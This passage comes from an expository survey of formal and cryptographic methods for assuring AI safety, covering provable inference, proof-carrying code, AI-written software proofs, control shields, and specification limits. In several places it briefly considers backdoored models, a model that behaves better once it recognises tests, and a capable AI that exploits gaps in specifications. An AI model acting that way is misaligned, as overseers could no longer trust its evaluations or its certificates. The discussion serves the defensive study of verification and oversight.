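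A single prover can also be enough if the claim tolerates errors. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers computations whose result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. One of its protocols needs only about 1/ε spot checks, or on the order of 100 for ε = 1 percent, but it protects only against provers with limited computing power. "Every input is safe" is again a bad fit, since one unsafe input makes it false. "At most 1 percent of inputs are unsafe" is closer to what the method can handle, but a developer can often support that claim by random testing alone.

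### Training the prover and the verifier

In the protocols described so far, people write the rules the verifier uses to question the prover and judge its answers. Hammond and Adam-Day instead train neural networks as both prover and verifier. The verifier learns from labelled examples, such as programs marked correct or incorrect, how to question a stronger prover that it can't trust. The task must be one that the prover can solve but the verifier can't solve alone.

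In theory, one prover and one verifier that exchange many messages can handle any problem in PSPACE, and two provers extend this to NEXP. A game designed by Cem Anil and colleagues allows only one message from the prover, which limits it to NP. Hammond and Adam-Day later found a task that has a valid proof system, but optimal play in this game doesn't guarantee one.

"Neural Interactive Proofs" tested several protocols on comparing small graphs and on checking code with language models. Such experiments can show that a trained verifier works against the provers it has been tested with, but soundness is a claim about every possible prover, including ones that exploit a weakness that training never revealed. Proving soundness for a neural verifier would itself be a neural network verification problem. Related experiments have given mixed results. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues found that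 repeated training made a verifier harder to fool, while Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate improved only slightly on the verifier's unaided judgement.

Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum avoid this difficulty by training only the prover. Their self-proving models give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verifier with mathematically proven soundness. In one experiment, they trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 42 and 30, the model could answer 6 and add that 6 = 3 · 30 − 2 · 42. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. The equation implies that any number that divides both 42 and 30 also divides 6, so no common divisor is larger.

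No model can make this verifier accept a wrong answer on any input. The completeness guarantee is weaker, because a self-proving model only has to succeed on most inputs from a given distribution. When it fails, the user gets no certified answer. The method also assumes that the task already has a proof system and that the model can learn to produce the proofs. It certifies only individual answers, so a model could prove that every common divisor it finds is correct and still behave dangerously when asked about something else.

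### Proving which model gave an answer

Cryptographers can also compress an interactive proof into a single file. A hash function, which scrambles data into unpredictable numbers, generates the verifier's random questions, so the prover can produce the whole exchange alone. The result is called a SNARK, and a zkSNARK also hides the prover's secret data. Unlike the sum-check protocol, a SNARK is sound only against provers that lack the computing power to break the cryptography.

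On 2 November 2026, Anthropic and researchers from several other institutions presented FlashProve, a zkSNARK system for language models. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that users can't currently tell whether an answer came from the model they asked for or from a substitute. FlashProve publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and then proves for each request that the model with these weights produced the answer.

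The table shows its costs for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives these figures for a prover with one H100 GPU.

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, for about 16 million requests |
| Proving | about 110 tokens per second |
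| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking this proof on ordinary processors | 17 to 21 seconds |
| GPU time compared with running the model normally | about 72 to 94 times as much |

The speed depends on proving many requests together. It falls to 17 tokens per second for a single request, and no request can exceed 1,024 tokens (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). That limit is too low for most work by AI agents, and the overhead is too high for routine use. A developer could still prove a random sample of its answers, as long as it can't predict which ones will be chosen.

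FlashProve uses Lean to prove that its protocol is sound, complete and zero-knowledge. But it doesn't guarantee that the Lean version, the technical paper and the running code match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

These proofs are feasible because they concern one run of the model. An honest prover only has to carry out that run and record it in a suitable form. The proof shows that the model with a given fingerprint gave a particular answer to a particular prompt, which is as easy to prove for a model with a backdoor as for a safe one. The proof doesn't even show that the answer is harmless.

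Other ways to establish which model is running require less computation. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes confidential computing, in which a chip produces evidence that nobody has tampered with the code it runs. The user has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's physical security, while a SNARK requires no trust in the hardware.

### Carrying a safety certificate

Proofs of inference help with safety when there is already other evidence that a particular set of weights is safe. A regulator could approve a model, record its fingerprint and then require proofs that the company's servers run this model and not a later version. Razzaq lists this among the uses Anthropic has in mind. How much assurance the proofs provide depends on the evidence behind the approval.

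A developer can also use a SNARK to prove a model's test results without revealing the model. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, propose this for accuracy scores, bias tests and safety checks. At FlashProve's speed, proving the 3,000 full-length answers needed to support a failure rate below one in a thousand would take one GPU about eight hours, and checking the proofs would take about 14 hours. The developer has to commit to the weights before anyone draws the test prompts, or it could train a model to pass those particular tests. The proofs can't show whether the model behaved better because it recognised the tests.

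Hiding the weights would be most useful in a real safety proof. Checking a certificate like Marabou's requires knowing the network, and developers of frontier models regard their weights as trade secrets. With a zkSNARK, a developer could prove that it knows weights with a given fingerprint and a certificate of their safety that the standard checker accepts. The regulator would learn that the model meets the specification and nothing else about the weights. Proofs of inference could then show that each answer came from the certified model.

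The same method could help with proofs that are too long for outsiders to check. A developer who had found a 200-terabyte proof could run the checker once, using many times the usual computation, and publish a SNARK of perhaps a few megabytes showing that the checker had accepted the proof. Regulators, customers and competitors could then confirm the result on ordinary computers. However, the developer needs the full proof to produce the SNARK, so the method would not help with proofs that are too long to write down.

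## Is it enough to verify outputs and surrounding software?

Developers can check a model's outputs before anyone uses them, even if they can't prove anything about the model itself. Suppose a hospital asks a model for a rota in which every shift has enough nurses and nobody works more than 12 hours at a stretch. Scheduling problems like this are often NP-hard, so finding a good rota may take a very capable model, but an ordinary program can check one in a single pass through the table.

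If the hospital discards every rota that fails the check, then every rota it uses obeys the rules, whatever the prompt was and however the model works. This is a universal property of the combined system, and its proof doesn't use the model's weights. The hardness theorems don't rule out such a proof, because they concern properties that depend on what the network computes. A hostile model can still pick the worst rota that the rules allow, for example one that gives the same nurse every night shift.

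Programs are harder to check than rotas because a program can run on any number of inputs. The claim that it behaves well on all of them is again universal, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide such a claim for every program. Proof-carrying code avoids this problem by requiring the program's producer to supply the proof.

### Code that comes with a proof

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, developed the method for operating systems that have to run code from sources they don't trust. It has five steps:

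1. The host publishes a safety policy, such as "the program reads only the memory that the host has assigned to it".
2. The producer sends a program together with a formal proof that the program obeys the policy.
3. The host's software goes through the program and lists the conditions that must hold for it to obey the policy.
4. A small proof checker tests whether the proof establishes those conditions.
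5. If it does, the host runs the program at full speed. If not, the host rejects the program.

For example, a program might add up n numbers stored at positions 0 to n − 1. It starts with i = 0 and, while i < n, reads position i and adds 1 to i. The only condition on the host's list is that i lies between 0 and n − 1 at every read. The producer proves this by showing that i lies between 0 and n at the start of every round. This is true at first because i = 0. The program reads only if i < n, so the host's condition holds at every read, and adding 1 then leaves i no larger than n. The same proof works for every n. If the programmer had written i ≤ n instead, the program would also read position n, and no valid proof would exist.

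Programmers call a statement like "i lies between 0 and n" a loop invariant. Finding the right invariant can be very difficult, but checking a proposed one is routine, so the host can leave finding it to the producer. The host doesn't need to know whether the producer is a person or an AI system, but it must confirm that the proof belongs to the program it received. The book chapter *Proof-Carrying Code* lists this among the host's checks, along with whether the proof follows the agreed rules and concerns the right policy.

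The producer can also choose which program to prove safe, since many programs do the same job and some have short proofs. If it can't find an invariant, it can add a line that stops the program whenever i is out of range. This makes the proof trivial, although the program runs a little slower. Some safe programs have no short proof, but the producer rarely has to use those programs.

### What AI has proved about software

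For a long time, such proofs took too much work for most producers. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took around 20 person-years. AI models can now do most of the work of writing such proofs.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published results for 123 open-source libraries that already had fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of random inputs and check whether it crashes. The researchers turned 239 of these tests into theorems, and Claude wrote the proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked every proof.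 The project took a few weeks.

There are more than 10 to the power of 150 million such inputs, but a proof can follow the structure of these libraries, which programmers built from loops and functions that each do a limited job. Nobody has found comparable structure in the weights of a language model.

The proofs are still very long, totaling about 180 million lines according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

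These guarantees have limits. Where Claude had to fix a bug, the proof covers the corrected code, not the version people have installed. Some targets remained unproved. The proofs cover only the functions the fuzz tests reach, and a library that never crashes can still return wrong answers. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program with all its libraries built in, running on a RISC-V processor, but most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load shared libraries at run time.

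Other researchers have started to close that gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for a complete x86 program that uses glibc, a common but complicated version of the standard C library. The glibc routine that the program uses to compare two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 and 4 in the simpler library that Anthropic used. The proof still assumes one processor model and a single-threaded program with its libraries built in.

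Stronger properties than the absence of crashes can also be proved. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the encryption behind the messaging app Signal, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. The proofs have about 6.5 million lines of Lean and rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, mainly the specification and a description of the processor. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library.

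In these projects, AI mostly proved things about code that people had written. Language models wrote all the code of Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library, so it is closer to proof-carrying code produced by an AI. The code is in assembly language, which is fast but hard for people to review. For each algorithm, a Lean proof shows that the code computes the right result and that its running time doesn't depend on secret data, so an eavesdropper can't learn the key by timing the code. The developers can therefore let the models optimise the code as aggressively as they like.

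Even when a program has been proved correct, the software it runs on can contain bugs. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzz tests of a verified compression program that exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime.

The same methods could secure the software that confines an AI agent. If a proof shows that a sandbox never lets a program open files outside one folder, it holds for every model inside the sandbox, including one with an undetectable backdoor. The proof doesn't cover what the model writes into files in that folder, or what it tells the people who read them.

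### Shields for machines in motion

An AI system that controls a machine may have to choose several actions every second. Engineers can place a shield between the system and the machine, which is a small verified program that checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues showed how to use shields with reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error and so may try dangerous actions.

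Suppose a car has to stop before a barrier. Its speed is v metres per second and the barrier is d metres away. Full braking takes 5 metres per second off its speed every second, so the car needs v²/10 metres to stop. The shield enforces the rule

v² ≤ 10 · d

This is a speed limit that falls as the barrier gets closer, from 20 metres per second at 40 metres away to 10 metres per second at 10 metres.

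Every half-second, the controller proposes an acceleration a between −5 and 2. The shield calculates what the speed and distance would be half a second later:

v′ = v + a/2 and d′ = d − v/2 − a/8

If v′² ≤ 10 · d′, the shield allows the action. Otherwise it applies the brakes fully. (If the car would come to a halt within the half-second, the shield only checks that it halts before the barrier.)

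At 15 metres per second and 30 metres from the barrier, the car satisfies the rule, since 225 is less than 300. If the controller proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the speed would rise to 16 and the distance would shrink to 22.25. The shield brakes instead, because 256 is more than 222.5. If the controller proposes a constant speed, the distance would shrink to 22.5 and both sides of the rule would equal 225. The shield allows this, but it must then apply full braking until the car stops, exactly at the barrier.

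The safety proof is by induction. Under full braking, v² and 10 · d fall at the same rate, so if the rule holds before the shield brakes, it also holds afterwards. The shield allows any other action only if the rule will hold when that action ends. A car that starts within the rule therefore never hits the barrier. The proof would be the same if the controller were a network with a trillion parameters.

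The proof depends on the brakes and on the measured distance. On a wet road where full braking slows a car by only 3 metres per second each second, a car that starts braking at 15 metres per second, 22.5 metres from the barrier, would hit it at about 9.5 metres per second. Engineers can allow for this by assuming weaker brakes, but then the shield will slow the car unnecessarily on dry roads. If a neural network estimates the distance from camera images, as TaxiNet does, engineers face the same verification problem for that network.

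A shield also needs a safe action to fall back on, such as braking. A chatbot can nearly always refuse to answer, so the difficulty is deciding when it should.

### Outputs without a checkable policy

A checker needs a rule that a program can apply. No one has written such a rule for deciding whether medical advice is sound, or whether a message persuades people honestly or manipulates them. A developer can train a second neural network to judge the model's answers, and this may catch many bad ones. But the guarantee then depends on that network, as it does with trained verifiers in interactive proofs.

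Long plans are difficult for a different reason. An agent that spends three months replacing a company's payroll system takes thousands of steps, and each may be permissible by itself. The braking rule works because it ensures that a safe way out remains after every step, which can be checked with a formula from physics. Nobody has a formula for whether a company could still recover from everything an agent has changed. A developer can enforce limits such as "never spend more than £1,000" or "never delete a backup". These limits are useful, but they cover only the harms that someone thought to list.

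Code with a valid proof can still do harm that its policy doesn't rule out. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) stresses that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, so a program proven never to misuse memory could still send customers' records to a stranger.

### The price of rejecting everything else

A host that requires proofs also rejects good programs whose producer couldn't prove them safe. In 2025, this would have ruled out most programs AI could write. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites a test of 189 programming tasks in Lean, in which OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6 percent of the tasks but completed the full proof for only 4.9 percent, so a host requiring proofs would have rejected at least 93 percent of the correct programs.

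How often models can produce verified programs depends heavily on the language. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), they succeeded on 27 percent of tasks in Lean and 82 percent in Dafny, where an automatic solver fills in many of the routine steps. Most of these tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code. The projects from late 2026 are far larger, so the effort needed to meet a demand for proofs has fallen quickly for software with a clear policy, and it will probably fall further.

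Better provers don't help with outputs that have no checkable policy. A host that accepts only checked outputs has to block all of these, even the good ones. For example, a hospital could use a rota the model produced, but it couldn't let the model explain to a nurse why her shifts had changed.

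## Is specification a tighter limit than computation?

Nobody has written a rule that defines sound medical advice, so a program couldn't check for it with any amount of computing power. This obstacle is separate from the computational hardness of verification, and it would remain even if an oracle could answer every coNP question correctly and instantly. Developers would have to trust the oracle's answers, since short proofs of them might not exist, but running time would no longer matter for those questions. Developers could settle some safety claims within minutes, but others, such as the claim that a model gives sound medical advice, would be no closer to a proof than before.

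### What a free oracle could settle

The developer could check robustness within a fixed pixel distance by asking the oracle a single question, whatever the size of the network. If a bad picture exists, the developer could find one by asking more questions. Suppose each of 3,072 colour values may rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same. The developer asks whether some bad picture has the first value raised and, if not, whether one has it lowered. The developer then fixes that value accordingly and moves on to the next. This takes at most 6,144 further questions.

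Claims about language models would be just as easy to settle when a program can recognise a violation. Suppose a bank gives its chatbot a customer's secret code so that it can check who is calling. The chatbot should reveal nothing about the code to anyone who doesn't already have it. The bank fixes the random numbers used for sampling, so the same input always gets the same reply. It can then state the requirement exactly: for every message of up to 1,000 tokens, and every two codes that don't appear in the message, the chatbot gives the same reply whichever code it holds. A violation consists of one message and two codes, and running the model on the message once with each code confirms it. Whether the claim holds is therefore a coNP question, even for a model with a trillion parameters.

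The oracle would also help developers estimate the rate of failures too rare to sample. In 1986, Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani, building on work by Larry Stockmeyer, showed that a randomised program with such an oracle can estimate to within a few percent how many inputs have an easily checked property. With the oracle, a developer could estimate even a failure rate of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

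The claim "This model never helps anyone cause serious harm" is different, because the developer can't even pose it to the oracle. The oracle would need a program that reads a prompt and a reply and reports whether the reply helps to cause serious harm. Writing that program is difficult partly because the developer has to decide what counts as helping, since even a chemistry lesson helps a poisoner a little. It is also difficult because whether a set of instructions works depends on chemistry and on what the reader already knows, and the oracle can't measure anything and can only work from what people have written down.

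Using a second network as the judge wouldn't supply the missing definition of harm. The oracle could confirm that no prompt produces a reply that the judge scores as harmful, but without that definition it couldn't check for harmful replies that the judge scores as harmless.

### Proofs about the physical world

Engineers used formal methods to check the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The check covered faults in the program but not a torn parachute or a defective transistor, which could also have ended the mission. Proving that the rover would land safely would require a formal model of both the rover and Mars, and the proof would be only as reliable as that model.

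For the most serious AI risks, such a model may be out of reach. Dalrymple and colleagues want to bound the risk that a DNA sequence helps someone make a pathogen. Predicting from first principles what an unknown virus does to people would require something like a simulation of the human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of one deliberately simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all more complicated. Simulating a body would also require data on its starting state. In 2024, Google researchers finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Mapping a whole brain at the same level of detail would produce about a million times as much.

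Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that adding a world model and a specification has only moved the problem "around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather people spent that time working out directly which threats matter and why.

Supporters of provable safety have a good answer to the DNA example, which is to prove something narrower. A synthesis machine could refuse every sequence that lacks a digital signature from a biosafety authority. The specification then concerns only signatures and the machine's electronics, so no one has to simulate a body. The authority's experts still decide which sequences are harmless, and the proof covers only whether the machine follows their decisions. Someone must also establish that the machine in the laboratory matches the one described in the proof. Sensors that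 delete the machine's keys when someone opens it would help, but their reliability is another claim about hardware.

A world model also doesn't have to be exact. Take a weight of 1 kilogram on a spring that pulls it back with a force of 4 newtons per metre. Its energy is

E = ½v² + 2x²

where v is its speed in metres per second and x its distance from the resting point in metres. If the weight starts 0.3 metres out at 0.8 metres per second, E is 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.5. Without an outside push, the energy never rises, so 2x² can't exceed 0.5 and the weight never gets further than 0.5 metres from the resting point. This holds forever, without any simulation. The engineer needs only an upper limit on the starting energy, and the proof survives friction that the model leaves out, because friction removes energy.

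Engineers use conservative models of this kind to build bridges that stand for a century. However, their design rules are written for designers who want the bridge to stand. Somebody who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every written rule and exploit what the rules leave out. Similarly, programmers treat computer memory as stored bits that change only when a program writes to them. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading one row of memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows, and attackers have since used this to break into systems. A capable AI system that looks for ways around a specification would be a much more persistent attacker. So conservative models remove the need to simulate everything, but they may still omit the one effect an adversary needs.

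A specification can be easier to write for a whole system than for one of its components. *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, which lists formal specification among the main challenges, gives the example of a car with automatic emergency braking. Nobody can define mathematically which images show an obstacle, but an engineer can require the car to keep a minimum distance from obstacles. That requirement is precise, but proving that the car meets it requires a model of the road, the car and the camera. ARIA's researchers work on claims of this form. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, their certificates are meant to show that a controller combined with a world model meets its specification. The programme's turn to cybersecurity under Ammann makes the modelling easier, because most of what has to be modelled there is already code.

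### Whose definition of harm?

People may also disagree about what an AI system should never do. Yao presents this as a specification barrier alongside the complexity barrier. In Yao's theorem, each stakeholder considers some set of outputs catastrophic, and a system is safe for everyone only if it avoids all of these sets. Each set may be reasonable by itself, yet together they can cover every possible output. For example, a system asked for a map of a disputed border would have no acceptable reply if one government forbade maps that show its rival's version, the rival forbade all other maps, and a third group objected to any refusal to show a map.

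The theorem shows that this can happen, not that it usually does. If all stakeholders accept one common output, such as a refusal, their forbidden sets can't cover every output. Disagreement also varies by subject, and hardly anyone wants a chatbot to give instructions for making nerve agents. Yao adds that specifications must become more complex as AI systems become more capable, which may be true, but capability doesn't appear in the theorem. The theorem does imply that a new stakeholder can make a certified system unsafe without any change to the system, and a faster verifier wouldn't prevent this.

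### When a proof misses its target

Even a claim that everyone agrees on has to be translated into formal language, and the translation can go wrong. Terence Tao's *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (2026) describes how an AI tool mistranslated an inequality containing the term n^(3/2) into Lean. Lean rounds down when dividing whole numbers, so 3/2 became 1 and the term became n. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof quickly proved the wrong inequality, whereas a human might have noticed that it was suspiciously easy.

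Tao expects that, if the final theorem is stated correctly, such errors will get corrected, because a wrong intermediate result creates problems as soon as someone tries to use it. A safety specification lacks this protection because it corresponds to the final theorem, so no later proof would expose an error in it before the system is deployed.

A larger dispute followed OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down in finite time. Lean confirms the theorem, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that parts of the Lean proof differ from the written proof. To control m derivatives of one function, the written proof requires bounds on m + 4 derivatives of another, while the Lean proof requires m + 5. Elsewhere, the Lean proof uses a different argument to establish a different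 bound. They conclude that the Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof is correct.

They also give a school-level example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

Such differences matter less for a safety certificate than they do in mathematics, because a regulator can accept a proof that takes another route as long as the final statement is true and means what it should. Mismatches in the definitions are more dangerous. Bastounis and colleagues point out that Lean returns 0 when asked for the smallest whole number with a property that no whole number has. Lean also defines any number divided by zero as 0. A specification that requires the number of harmful answers divided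 by the number of reviewed answers to stay below 0.001 would therefore hold for a company that reviewed no answers.

They argue that no AI can reliably prevent such mistakes. Deciding whether a definition refers to anything can be harder than the halting problem, so even an oracle far stronger than the free one couldn't resolve every ambiguity. This is again a theorem about all possible texts, but the author of a particular specification can say what they meant or choose definitions whose meaning is easy to check.

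Whether AI can help write good specifications is therefore a practical question. ARIA planned AI assistants to help people write and review world models and safety specifications, and look through examples of what a guarantee permits. The evidence so far is mixed. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. For one of the books, Meta reported that 56 percent of the target statements had been formalised. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined that book and couldn't find a single formalised statement without a fatal error. Other AI systems had done most of the checking that the translations were faithful to the textbooks. Models have improved since then, but a compiler can't detect that a formal statement differs in meaning from the original.

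Some systems can partly check whether a formal translation is faithful. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes Pistis, a system that translated proofs from three books of Euclid's *Elements* into Lean while enforcing five conditions that every faithful translation must meet. A person or a language model still has to judge whether the result is faithful, because a translation can meet all five conditions without capturing everything the author intended. *FaithSieve* (2026) uses Lean to check small steps of a proof and treats success as strong evidence only when the formal statement matches the written step.

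Verified software has had similar faults. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that it translates programs correctly. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it with random programs and found that it sometimes produced an instruction for PowerPC processors containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The proof was valid for the processor as CompCert's developers had described it, but their description left out the size limit. A proof with an incomplete specification can still remove most errors. The same tests found no wrong translations in the parts of CompCert that the proof covered, but found some in every conventional compiler tested.

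Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, recommends dropping the phrase "formally verified software" and instead naming the program and the properties proved about it. He guesses that AI has increased the amount of verified software perhaps a thousandfold. Experts used to review the definitions behind a few famous projects, but they can't do that for thousands of projects. He also expects specifications to become harder to write as software gets closer to its users. A database has a fairly clear standard of correctness, but whether a screen layout is correct depends on what people find comfortable.

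### Where computation is still the limit

The bank's requirement for its chatbot has none of these problems. It fits in one sentence, refers to nothing outside the model and covers every way of leaking the code, including spelling it backwards or hinting at its first digit. Yet no one seems to have published a proof that a large language model meets such a requirement. Wurm showed that checking whether a private input influences the output is coNP-complete even for ReLU networks. The robustness of small vision transformers is equally well specified, but the best tool still left more than a third of those competition problems unsolved.

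Yao's coNP-completeness theorem supports the same point, because it assumes a function that scores the harm of every output. A perfect definition of harm would let developers put their question to an oracle, but they would still have no answer without an oracle.

Computation therefore seems to be the tighter limit for claims about what a network computes, and specification for claims about what happens to people. For ordinary software, the difficulty has shifted quickly toward specification. AI has proved that 123 libraries don't crash on the tested functions, so the harder task for many programs may now be to say what they should do apart from not crashing.

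The bank can also avoid its problem by keeping the code outside the chatbot and having an ordinary program compare it with what the caller enters. That isn't possible when the model's task requires using the secret. For example, an AI agent that negotiates the price of a house has to use the most its client will pay in choosing its offers. Requiring it to make the same offers regardless of that figure would make it useless, so someone still has to specify how much the offers may reveal.

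### Richer specifications are harder to check

A specification that comes closer to what people want can also take more computation to check. Suppose an agent's operators want to be able to undo any damage it does. They need to verify that for every sequence of actions the agent might take, some repair exists. Finding a harmful sequence isn't enough to refute this, because one must also rule out every possible repair. In general, such problems are in a class one level above coNP, like the search for backdoor triggers, so even the free oracle probably couldn't settle them efficiently.

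A realistic world model assigns probabilities to events, which adds another difficulty. The specification might require that no plan have more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Checking this exactly means counting outcomes for every plan, and theorists believe exact counting is much harder than any problem in NP or coNP. Most of this extra difficulty disappears if the developer can accept an answer that may be off by a factor of two, because approximate counting needs little more than the free oracle.

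Developers can sometimes avoid the extra level by choosing the repair in advance. The shield that stops a car before a barrier relies only on full braking, so it forbids a few manoeuvres that clever steering could have made safe. Similarly, an agent that replaces a payroll system could be required to make and test a backup before every change, so that the repair is always to restore the backup. A program can check that the agent follows this rule, but restoring the backup won't recover wages that the system has already paid to the wrong people.
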